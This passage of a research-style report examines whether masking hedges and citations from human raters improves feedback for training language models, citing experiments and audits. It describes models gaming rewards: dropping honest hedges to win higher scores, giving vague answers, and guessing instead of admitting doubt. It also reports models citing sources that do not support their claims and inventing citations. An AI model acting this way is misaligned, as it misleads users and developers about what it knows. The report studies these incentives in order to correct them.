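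In a typical trial in the 2012 analysis, misclassifying about 3% of patients was enough to produce the exaggeration, and the two kinds of assessor agreed on most of the rest. Similarly, masked and unmasked raters in a pilot of a masked interface might agree on 97 answers in 100, but if the other three all favor the confident answer, a reward model can still learn from them.

Moustgaard, Clayton, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2020) examined 1,153 trials in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* and found no average difference in results between trials with and without blinded patients, healthcare providers or assessors. The ratio for double-blind trials compared with the rest was 1.02, where 1 means no difference.

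Both results can be right because they answer different questions. The 2012 analysis compared two judgments of the same patients, while the 2020 analysis compared different trials. Those trials can differ in their patients and methods as well as in blinding, which might hide an effect of blinding or create the appearance of one. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of this research, rates confidence in the comparisons within trials as moderate and in those between trials as low. Moustgaard and colleagues say that blinding may matter less than people think, or that their method may have missed its effect, and they recommend keeping blinding as a safeguard.

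The effect of blinding also depends on the kind of outcome. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that blinding assessors had a negligible effect (a ratio of 1.01) in studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes, but that studies of subjective outcomes clearly exaggerated treatment effects when assessors were not blinded. By analogy, masking should reduce bias most for questions such as "Which answer is more helpful?" and least for a date that the rater looks up.

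The analogy with clinical trials is limited in two ways. Trial assessors often hope that the new treatment works, while raters may not care which answer is better. Assessors also seldom need to know who had the treatment, but a hedge may be an accurate warning that raters should take into account.

### Résumés without names

Hiding information can also hurt the people that hiding it was meant to protect. In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015), Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon evaluated a program in which the French public employment service made résumés anonymous. Firms could choose whether to take part, and the researchers randomly assigned those that did to receive résumés with or without names. Firms that received anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates than firms that saw names.

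The economists give two reasons. Firms that volunteered may already have treated minority candidates comparatively well. Recruiters also seem to have discounted weak points in a résumé when they could see that the candidate belonged to a minority, but taken them at face value when the name was hidden.

A hedge can influence a rater as the name on a résumé can influence a recruiter. A rater who sees "I'm not certain" beside a date that is off by one year may be lenient because the model warned it might be wrong, while the same date without the hedge looks like a careless error. If raters had been giving models credit for admitting doubt, hiding the hedges could lower those models' scores. The comparison with résumés ends there, because a recruiter chooses among people and has no recorded right answer to check against.

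The result is also a reason not to test a masked interface only on volunteers, who may already be more likely than other raters to discount hedges and references.

### Judging before the advice arrives

In the experiments closest to delayed reveal, a person answers a question alone, then sees an AI's answer and may revise. In a rating interface, however, the rater sees the models' answers from the start ("1968" and "1967" in the transplant pair), so those claims can influence the verdict even while the references are hidden.

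In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles each. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation for it, and they could change their answer at each step. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
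| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made people more confident without making them more accurate. If references affect raters in the same way, revealing them would make raters more confident in their verdicts but no more accurate.

The final scores were far below the AI's 76%, so participants apparently rejected a lot of correct advice. But we can't tell whether answering first caused this, because no participants saw the AI's answer from the start.

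In a second experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer straight away, on puzzles where the AI was right 60% of the time. They scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what else they saw. That is much closer to the AI's own score than in the first experiment, but the people and the puzzles were different, so the contrast is only suggestive. Participants also followed the AI when it was wrong. Those who read an explanation written by a language model found the right answer in only 16.2% of these cases.

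One group of 20 people saw the AI's probability for every possible answer, the sort of information that masking would hide. They did not score significantly better than people who saw only the AI's answer. The same was true for logic questions from a law school admission test, where people with the probabilities got 47.0% right and people without them got 48.5%. These groups are too small to rule out a modest benefit from seeing the probabilities, but the results do not suggest that hiding them would reduce accuracy much.

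In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. Performance generally improved, though practice could explain some of this, since everyone worked alone first. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone accepted wrong advice from the AI.

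A standard measure of how far people follow such advice is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

An expert who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research that found the weight is usually about 0.3. They analyzed their own data with a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did.

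The AI influenced the experts more under time pressure, which is worrying for ratings because many raters work quickly. However, the experts had made their first estimates two weeks earlier, and a rater whose verdict is still on the screen might hold on to it more firmly.

### The answer key can mislead

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once without AI and once with it, four weeks apart. In the AI session, they had to record a diagnosis and a confidence rating before they saw the AI's diagnosis. Their answers matched the labels that came with the images 60.4% of the time without AI and 65.3% with it, a significant gain.

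The researchers then had one radiologist and two radiology residents grade the same images independently. This panel found 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to grade. On the other 27, the students got 78.4% right without AI and 80.8% with it, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

The AI had learned from labels in the same public collection, so it could have picked up their mistakes. A student who agreed with one of those mistakes would then have counted as correct. A test of masking could have the same problem if it took its answer key from another language model, because raters who shared that model's errors would look accurate. Dates such as 3 December 1967 are safer material because researchers can check them in historical records.

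Every student judged first in the AI session, so this experiment, too, can't tell us what judging first added.

### Resisting good advice as well as bad

*Who Goes First?* (2022), by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI tool. Some saw the AI's findings at once, and others had to record a provisional reading first. Those who recorded a reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, and less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They also found the AI less useful, although recording a reading didn't lengthen the task.

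Committing to an answer first therefore seems to make people more stubborn without making them more discerning. The sample is small, but the result fits an exploratory finding by Cohen and colleagues. For each extra point of confidence in their first answer on the five-point scale, people had about 42% lower odds of switching to an AI answer that contradicted it. Some of this reluctance is sensible, because people who are surer may be right more often.

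*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports more favorable results from an experiment with 199 people. It tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, one of which required an answer before the suggestion appeared. Taken together, the designs reduced people's tendency to follow wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A developer who introduces delayed reveal will probably get some complaints, but they wouldn't prove that the design has failed.

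Whether it helps for raters to stick to their first verdicts depends on how often the information they see later is right. Suppose raters mark claims correct or incorrect before seeing the references, and the references then contradict 100 of their verdicts. The references are right in 70 of those cases and the raters in 30. If committing to a verdict first makes raters keep an extra 10% of these verdicts, regardless of who is right, they avoid 3 mistakes and miss 7 corrections. If the raters were right in 70 of the cases instead, they would avoid 7 mistakes and miss 3 corrections.

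Raters' resistance to revising their judgments therefore helps when a reference is invented or irrelevant, but does harm when the reference would correct them. Accepting a revision only if the rater points to a passage in the source could reduce the harm, but none of these experiments tested that rule.

### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic scientists have the most developed procedure for judging first. Knowing a suspect's DNA profile can affect how an analyst reads an unclear sample from a crime scene. In *Sequential Unmasking* (2008), Krane, Ford and colleagues proposed that the analyst interpret the crime-scene sample and record the result before seeing the suspect's profile. A later version, linear sequential unmasking, restricts how analysts may revise that first reading and requires them to document any changes. Delayed reveal with a locked verdict follows the same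 order, with raters recording their verdict before they see the references.

The best-known outcome data are more about bias from background information than about how well blinding prevents it. For *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2011), Dror and Hampikian gave 17 analysts a DNA mixture from a real criminal case without telling them the background. The original analysts, who knew the background, had concluded that a suspect could not be excluded. Only one of the 17 agreed, while twelve excluded the suspect and four called the evidence inconclusive.

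Nobody knows for certain which conclusion was right, and the new analysts disagreed among themselves even though none of them had the background, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between experts. They never learned the background, so the experiment tested withholding it entirely rather than delaying it. Forensic scientists have a carefully designed procedure for delaying it, but little evidence that doing so makes the final conclusion more accurate.

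## What a rater loses when hedges and citations are hidden

The main objection to masking is that extra information can't harm anyone who uses it well. An ideal reasoner who sees "I think" beside a date can ignore the hedge, so the best judgment with it is at least as good as the best judgment without it. The same is true of citations.

Several experiments described earlier suggest that people give too much credit to confidence and references. A rater who badly misuses a cue may do better without it. To know whether hiding a cue helps, we need to compare the weight raters give it with the weight it deserves.

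### How badly a rater must misuse a cue before hiding it helps

Suppose a rater estimates the chance that an answer is correct, partly from a cue such as how sure the wording sounds. Let c be the strength of the cue in a particular answer, measured as its distance above or below the average, and let s² be its variance, which is larger when the cue differs more between answers. The best estimate is

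best estimate = estimate from the other evidence + w∗ × c,

where w∗ is the weight the cue deserves. A rater who uses the weight w instead misses the best estimate by (w − w∗)c. Squaring that miss and averaging it over many answers gives an excess error of (w − w∗)²s².

If the interface hides the cue, the rater has only the other evidence to use. This is equivalent to giving the cue a weight of zero, so the excess error is w∗²s². Hiding the cue helps when (w − w∗)² is greater than w∗². If w∗ is positive, this happens only when w is more than 2w∗ or less than 0. Raters must either give the cue more than twice the weight it deserves or weight it in the wrong direction, for example by trusting hedged answers more when they are less reliable.

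| Rater's weight, as a multiple of the best weight | Excess error with the cue shown | Excess error with the cue hidden |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |

The errors are in multiples of w∗²s². A rater who gives the cue 50% too much weight still does much better with it than without it, so evidence that raters overweight a cue isn't enough to justify hiding it. But if a cue deserves no weight (w∗ = 0), any weight adds error, and hiding the cue can only help.

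The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The cue is uncorrelated with the rater's other evidence.** A model may hedge mostly on obscure questions, where the rater already has doubts. The hedge then adds less than it seems to, and a rater who counts both reasons in full will be too pessimistic.
- **Raters don't guess at the hidden cue.** If they read every masked answer as surer than average by an amount d, hiding the cue adds a further w²d² to the error. When raters compare two masked answers, the same shift applies to both and cancels out.
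- **Raters work equally hard either way.** A hedge may prompt a rater to look up the date, and hiding it removes the prompt. But raters who can't go by tone may look up more dates.
- **Average squared error is what matters.** A developer who would rather reject two correct answers than approve one false one needs a different measure.
- **All raters use the same weight.** If their weights vary, the excess error with the cue shown grows by s² times the variance of those weights. A reward model trained on many raters' choices averages out much of this variation, but not a tendency that most raters share.

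### How much a hedge reveals

To apply the condition, we need to know how well hedges predict errors. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Wrong with Confidence*, using five open-weight models, which anyone can download. They asked each model 142 factual questions in two forms. One form was complete, and the other left out the main subject, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief". The instructions didn't mention uncertainty, so any hedges were the models' own. The results below exclude replies that gave no answer or only asked what the user meant.

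| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| With a hedge | 11.1% | 24.7% |
| Without a hedge | 88.9% | 75.3% |

Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. A hedge therefore told a rater that an answer was more likely to be wrong, but three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

Sadi and colleagues use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the models' wording separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less sure than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. The models' wording scored 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect signal.

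The table shows why the score is so low. If we draw one right and one wrong answer at random, only the wrong one has a hedge in about 22 of 100 pairs, and only the right one does in about 8. In the other 70, both have a hedge or neither does. The transplant pair is one of the 8, because only Answer B, the right answer, has a hedge. Over many such pairs, a rater who knew nothing else would still do better by choosing the answer without the hedge than by guessing.

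### What one hedge should do to a rater's estimate

The same figures show how far a hedge should move a rater who already has some evidence. The odds that an answer is right are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. If the hedge is independent of the rater's other evidence, the rule is

new odds = old odds × (share of right answers with a hedge / share of wrong answers with a hedge).

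A rater who is 80% sure that an answer is right starts with odds of 4 to 1. Seeing a hedge multiplies those odds by 11.1/24.7, giving about 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance that the answer is right. Seeing no hedge multiplies them by 88.9/75.3, giving about 4.7 to 1, or 83%. The next table repeats this arithmetic for other starting probabilities. Sadi and colleagues did not test raters in this way.

| Rater's estimate before noticing the wording | After seeing a hedge | After seeing no hedge |
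|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 54% |
| 60% | 40% | 64% |
| 80% | 64% | 83% |
| 98% | 96% | 98% |

A rater who has found the date in a good source should hardly react to a hedge. If raters must mark each answer correct or incorrect, and choose whichever is more likely, the answer's wording should change their verdict only when their other evidence suggests a chance of between about 46% and 69% that the answer is correct. Hiding hedges therefore does the most harm when raters are close to guessing.

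A rater with no other evidence should respond to a hedge by lowering their estimate of the chance that the reply is right by 23.8 points, the gap between the two error rates. By the condition above, hiding the hedge would help that rater only if seeing it would lower the estimate by more than about 48 points. Published studies of raters don't report how far hedges lower these estimates. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment on capital cities, hedges made people much less likely to rely on a reply, but that doesn't prove they overreacted, because someone who correctly gave every hedged reply a 36% chance of being right would have good reason to look up all of those answers.

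Hiding hedges also removes only a modest amount of information. About 17% of the answers in the study had a hedge. Someone who knew only the overall error rate could reduce the squared error of their estimates by about 3% by learning which answers were hedged.

These numbers may not apply to the answers a particular developer collects. Half of the prompts were deliberately vague, and hedges were more informative on the complete ones, where they appeared in 22.3% of wrong answers and 8.2% of right answers. If a rater thinks an answer is 80% likely to be right, a hedge should lower that estimate to about 60% on a complete prompt, but only to about 71% on a vague one. Gemma 4 31B gave 61% of its wrong answers without a hedge, and Nemotron 3 Super gave 83% of its wrong answers without one. Sadi and colleagues tested no proprietary models and ran the reasoning models at their lowest reasoning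 setting.

The "unhedged" group also contains some weak hedges, because the scoring rules put "likely" in the same category as a plain statement. The two people who scored the wording agreed only moderately at first. They reread the definitions, scored the wording again and then agreed completely, so even careful readers needed practice to apply this definition of a hedge.

### Models whose wording tells more

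Hedges can be much more informative when a system has the model state its knowledge. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports the accuracy of the part of an answer that models gave "as far as I know", grouped by the wording they used.

| Wording | Qwen: share correct | Qwen: answers | Llama: share correct | Llama: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" or "certainly" | 79.9% | 626 | 70.9% | 1,025 |
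| "I believe" or "likely" | 41.7% | 120 | 51.2% | 484 |
| "Not sure" or "possibly" | 28.3% | 99 | 30.0% | 237 |
| None of these | 58.7% | 1,758 | 61.1% | 712 |

With Qwen, masking would make an answer with an 80% chance of being right look the same as one with a 28% chance. Boosters are also useful here, since answers with them were right more often than plain ones. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, by contrast, boosters were too rare (2.1% of wrong answers) to tell much about their usefulness. But two-thirds of Qwen's answers contained none of the listed wording, so masking would remove nothing from them.

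Even an informative hedge can do harm if readers can't tell which hedges are warranted. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared how often people accepted an AI's statements with and without hedges. In one condition, the researchers hedged only wrong statements, and people accepted the correct ones about as often as they did without any hedges (74% against 79%). In another, the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, which put them on 29 wrong statements and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for those wrong statements and from 87% to 49% for those correct ones.

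The numbers are small, and the differences in the second condition were not statistically significant. Still, the results suggest that an unreliable hedge can lead people to reject good answers, a mistake that masking the hedge would avoid. The evidence is indirect because these people were working with the AI, not rating its answers for training.

### Whether hedges reflect a model's own confidence

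A model's hedges could fail to track errors because the model is confident about things that are wrong or because its words don't match its confidence. Liu and Cohan examined how well words matched confidence in 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by asking it the same question several more times and calculating the share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these values across the sentences containing each marker. If "I think" appeared in three sentences with values of 60%, 70% and 80%, its average would be 70%.

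Within a dataset, the averages for different markers lay close together, with a standard deviation between 8% and 29% of their mean, depending on the model. Two phrases that sound quite different could therefore stand for nearly the same internal confidence.

The order of the markers looked more stable, but much of that consistency came from whether the model had hedged at all. For most models, the rankings on different datasets had a correlation of at least 0.68. However, the researchers had counted "no hedge" as a marker, and leaving it out often weakened the correlation sharply. It fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it stayed the same for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

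A developer who masks hedges but records whether each answer had one may therefore keep most of the information in them. Scoring each phrase out of 100, as in standardization, would suggest finer distinctions than the models reliably made. A marker's meaning also changed with the task. Confidence predictions based on a marker's average were typically off by 8 to 16 percentage points for new sentences from the same dataset, and by 12 to 29 points for sentences from a different one.

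Liu and Cohan told the models to use a marker when uncertain, so the results may not describe the hedges that models produce unprompted. A model can also be internally confident and wrong. If it gave the same wrong year every time, it would count as highly confident, and a "definitely" in its answer would match that confidence, but the rater would lose nothing useful if the word were hidden.

### How often a citation supports its claim

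Hiding a citation hurts a rater mainly if the source would have helped, so it matters how often cited pages support the claims attached to them. Recent audits report very different rates. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) checked the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked research reports written by models with web search, and *DeepTRACE* (2025) covers both AI search engines and systems that write such reports.

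| Audit | Answers examined | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Google summaries for trending searches | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google summaries for health questions | 57% of cited statements |
| Onweller and colleagues | Reports by 11 leading proprietary models | 39% to 77% |
| *DeepTRACE* | Answers and reports from public systems | 40% to 80% |

The two Google audits got different results partly because they used different questions. Trending searches tend to be simple, while the health questions averaged 44 words and often needed a detailed reply. Xu and colleagues also judged very small claims, 98,020 across all the summaries, whereas Agnoli and colleagues judged longer statements, which can fail because of a single unsupported detail. The checking software matters too, since the program Agnoli and colleagues used found support for only 47.1% of cited statements.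 They corrected this figure to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%) because the program had been stricter than human coders on a sample of 100.

Support rates are lower when auditors judge whole answers than when they judge single claims. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites earlier work by Wu and colleagues in which 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources, while about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support. If each of five statements in an answer has an independent 90% chance of being supported, the whole answer has only a 59% chance of being fully supported.

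A quick look at a source rarely exposes the problem. For the 11 leading models that Onweller and colleagues tested, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic.

More searching made the citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues let GPT-5.4 make 2 calls to its search tools, 79% of its cited claims passed a fact check, but with 150 calls only 17% did. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 80% to 58%. The links stayed on topic, so a long list of relevant references didn't show that a report was well supported.

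These scores may be too harsh. A language model did the fact-checking, and the researchers calibrated it by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its judgments. The fact-checking model failed any claim it was uncertain about. When a passage ended with a citation, the researchers' software also applied that citation to every earlier sentence in the passage that had none, so a source could fail for not supporting a sentence it wasn't meant to support. The researchers work at the consulting firm PwC, and the models they tested date from early 2026 or before.

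Models make up some of their citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were invented. It notes that checks of whether a source supports a claim usually assume that the source exists.

### Support and accuracy can come apart

A claim can be true even though its citation doesn't support it. Agnoli and colleagues graded Google's health summaries against lists of points physicians wrote for each question. They found no relationship between a summary's grade and the share of its cited statements that their citations supported (a correlation of 0.01). The 320 summaries without citations scored about as well as those with them, 40.4% against 39.2%.

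The derivation implies that these citations deserved almost no weight as a sign of accuracy. A rater who trusted a summary more because it had references would have done better not to see them. But the grades also measured completeness. About 89% of the accuracy points that summaries lost were for omissions, and a citation can't show that a summary is complete. The uncited summaries also tended to answer longer and riskier questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the cited ones. On short questions, support had a weak positive correlation of 0.06 with the grades.

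Answers can become more accurate even as their cited sources support them less. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes the company Oumi's analysis of Google's AI summaries before and after a change of model. The newer model was more accurate, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

One explanation is that a model may write an answer from what it learned in training and then look for pages that seem to match. Agnoli and colleagues consider this possible, though their data can't confirm it. If it is right, a rater can learn little from a citation about how the model arrived at its answer, and can use the citation only as a source to read.

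### What a rater can't check without sources

When an interface hides citations, raters can't tell whether a source exists or supports the answer's claims. In the health audit, one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. Google's summary included an instruction to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained it. A rater with the pages could have noticed the mismatch.

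There is also direct evidence from raters of model outputs on how much sources help them judge the content itself. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers judge whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The workers could search the web, and some also saw material from an AI fact-checker, in amounts that varied by group. The main results come from 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had the least confidence.

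| Help given to raters | Accuracy when the fact-checker was right | Accuracy when the fact-checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted passages | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Search results and passages made raters significantly more accurate when the fact-checker was right, and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. When raters also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts, they did even better on the sentences it got right, but significantly worse than unassisted raters on the sentences it got wrong. Showing raters a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also led them to follow the fact-checker's mistakes.

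The passages came from a fact-checker, not from citations in the answers, so the experiment doesn't show what hiding an answer's own citations would do. It does suggest that an interface that hides the three references under Answer A could make up for the loss by showing one independently chosen passage, such as a newspaper report dated December 1967, beside both answers. Raters would then have evidence to read without seeing which answer included references.

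The benefit may not last. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of workers, who had gained practice by then, unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, the passages no longer helped significantly. The full display of reasoning, verdicts and confidence now made raters less accurate overall.

### Restoring the hidden cues after the rating

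A developer can hide a cue from the rater but keep it in the database. The rater judges the content, and the developer then uses a statistical model to combine that verdict with the record of whether the answer had a hedge, and to weight the hedge appropriately.

Logistic regression is the usual tool for this. The developer takes a set of answers already known to be right or wrong, collects masked verdicts on them, and fits an equation such as

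log-odds that the answer is right = b₀ + b₁ × verdict + b₂ × hedge + b₃ × support,

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The verdict is 1 if the rater marked the answer correct and 0 if not, and the other two terms are likewise 1 or 0 depending on whether the answer had a hedge and whether a separate check found that its source supported the claim. Fitting chooses the values of b that make the known results as probable as possible.

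In the figures from Sadi and colleagues, a hedged answer has about 0.38 times the odds of being right that an unhedged one has, so b₂ is about −0.97. If 80% of the answers that masked raters judged correct were right, and hedges were independent of the raters' mistakes, the equation would give about a 64% chance of being right for the hedged answers in that group and 83% for the rest. An ideal rater who could see the hedges would have reached these estimates.

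Fitting also relaxes the independence assumption. If raters already tend to mark an answer wrong when the model would have hedged, the hedge adds less to their verdicts and b₂ is closer to zero. A citation count that predicts nothing would also get a weight near zero, even if it might have impressed the raters.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) use a version of this method with a single cue. They estimate how confident an answer sounds, then use logistic regression to predict from that confidence whether the answer is correct, a technique called Platt scaling. For example, a fitted weight of 0.5 with no other adjustment would turn an apparent confidence of 95% into about 81%. They tested the method on five model families but did not combine the result with human ratings.

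Jain and colleagues ran the closest test with human raters. Their fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the majority verdict across those runs. The system accepted the fact-checker's verdict when this share was above 62% and otherwise used the human raters' majority verdict. The raters saw neither the fact-checker's verdict nor its confidence.

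| Who decided | Accuracy on 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Human raters, by majority | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| Whichever the confidence rule selected | 89.3% |
| The same rule, with raters who saw passages | 91.3% |

The system gained from a confidence signal hidden from raters, while raters who saw the fact-checker's verdict and confidence tended to follow its mistakes. This supports leaving the weighting to the system. However, the signal was how often repeated runs of a fact-checker agreed, which was fairly well calibrated. Hedges in ordinary answers are a much weaker signal. The researchers also picked the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

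A developer can also use hidden hedges to decide which answers need more checking. In the figures from Sadi and colleagues, the 17% of answers with hedges contained about 25% of the errors. Sending those answers to a second rater would be a sensible use of money, but most of the errors would be in the other answers.

### Where statistical restoration falls short

The weights are reliable only if they are based on enough known answers. With 100 answers, of which 17 have hedges, the margin of error on the 23.8-point gap in accuracy would be about 25 points, so the developer couldn't be sure that hedges were related to accuracy. With 1,000 answers, the margin would shrink to about 8 points. The developer would need a sample of that size for each model and each broad kind of question, since hedges differed in meaning across both.

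Many questions have no answer key. Questions about dates and capital cities are easy to collect, but advice on handling a dispute with a landlord can't be marked right or wrong in the same way. Weights fitted on questions about dates may be wrong for such advice, and the developer would have no direct way to find out.

If citations are hidden from raters, statistics can still show how often answers with citations are right, but not what the cited sources contain. The database may show that Answer A had three references and that answers with three references are right 60% of the time. Only someone who opens the references will learn that one gives the year as 1967, which corrects the answer. If nobody ever reads them, the developer loses that correction permanently.

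The combined estimate also shouldn't replace the masked verdict in the database. It is a better guess at whether an answer is right, but it no longer reflects content alone. It would score "I think it was 1967" below "It was 1967", although both give the correct year.

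## How masked ratings shape the way a model expresses uncertainty

Developers collect ratings to change how a model answers, so we also need to judge masking by what the model learns from masked ratings. Suppose an interface hides all confidence markers, and an answer earns 1 point if the rater marks its claim correct and 0 otherwise. Four possible answers to the transplant question would earn the following rewards.

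| The model writes | The rater sees | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "It was definitely 1967" | "It was 1967" | 1 |
| "I think it was 1967, though I'm not certain" | "It was 1967" | 1 |
| "It was definitely 1968" | "It was 1968" | 0 |
| "I think it was 1968, though I'm not certain" | "It was 1968" | 0 |

Because raters can't see hedges or words like "definitely", a model gains nothing by bluffing or by expressing honest doubt. If it is unsure of a year, it gets the same rating whether or not it warns the user.

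When ratings don't reward confident or hedged wording, the rest of the training process determines how sure a model sounds. If the model is penalized for drifting from its starting point, as InstructGPT was, it would probably keep sounding about as sure as the answers it first imitated. Masked ratings can prevent training from making a model more overconfident, but they don't correct existing overconfidence.

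These consequences follow from how the reward is calculated. The evidence from training is indirect, because the experiments described below checked answers against answer keys and did not use masked human ratings.

### How a preference for confidence can return

Even when hedges are masked on the raters' screens, training can still penalize them if the reward model is given the original answers. In the figures from Sadi and colleagues, hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones. A reward model trained on such answers could predict the raters' verdicts better by giving hedged answers lower scores, although no rater had seen a hedge. The answering model could then get higher scores by dropping its hedges, without getting any more dates right.

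To prevent this, the developer has to mask every answer before the reward model reads it, both when training the reward model and when using it to score new answers. The masking program's mistakes also matter more at this stage. Raters still see any booster the program misses and can rate the answer higher because of it, so training would tend to favor those boosters.

A model can also express doubt by making the claim itself less precise. Masking leaves "in the late 1960s" in place because it is content, and a rater may mark it correct, so a model that doesn't know the year could earn full reward by being vague. "In the late 1960s" is an honest and fairly useful answer, but "in the twentieth century" would earn the same reward and help hardly anyone. A developer can ask raters to mark vague answers down, or accept only an exact year, but requiring an exact year gives the model a reason to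 guess.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model that is 10% sure of a date does better by guessing, which earns 0.1 points on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, however unsure the model is.

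They looked at ten influential benchmarks, which developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer containing false claims. In a later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*) again argue that grading on accuracy rewards unwarranted guessing.

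Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table applies this to a model that is 60% sure the year was 1967.

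| Confidence required | Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | "I don't know" |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues want graders to state the confidence threshold because when a model should abstain depends on it. If graders don't disclose the penalty for wrong answers, developers can't tell whether to aim for a model that abstains often or one that rarely does, since each can be best under some penalty.

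A masked interface could use the same scheme by letting raters mark each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The developer would assign the points, so raters wouldn't have to decide what an honest refusal is worth. This should help, since Hosking and colleagues found that refusing lowered raters' quality scores more than factual errors did. However, the scheme works only if raters judge each answer separately. If they instead chose between "I don't know" and "It was 1968", they would again have to decide what a refusal is worth.

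### A second score for confidence

Penalties for wrong answers teach a model when to abstain, but not how confident to sound when it answers. To train that, the developer can add a score that compares the model's stated confidence with the rater's judgment of the content. A program can calculate this score, so the rater doesn't need to see the stated confidence.

The usual choice is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. Let *q* be the stated confidence, and let *a* be 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it isn't. The score is

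(*q* − *a*)²,

and lower is better. Suppose that a model makes many claims like "It was 1967", and 60% of them are right. The table shows what it would pay for stating different levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Cost when right | Cost when wrong | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.16 × 2.25 = 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

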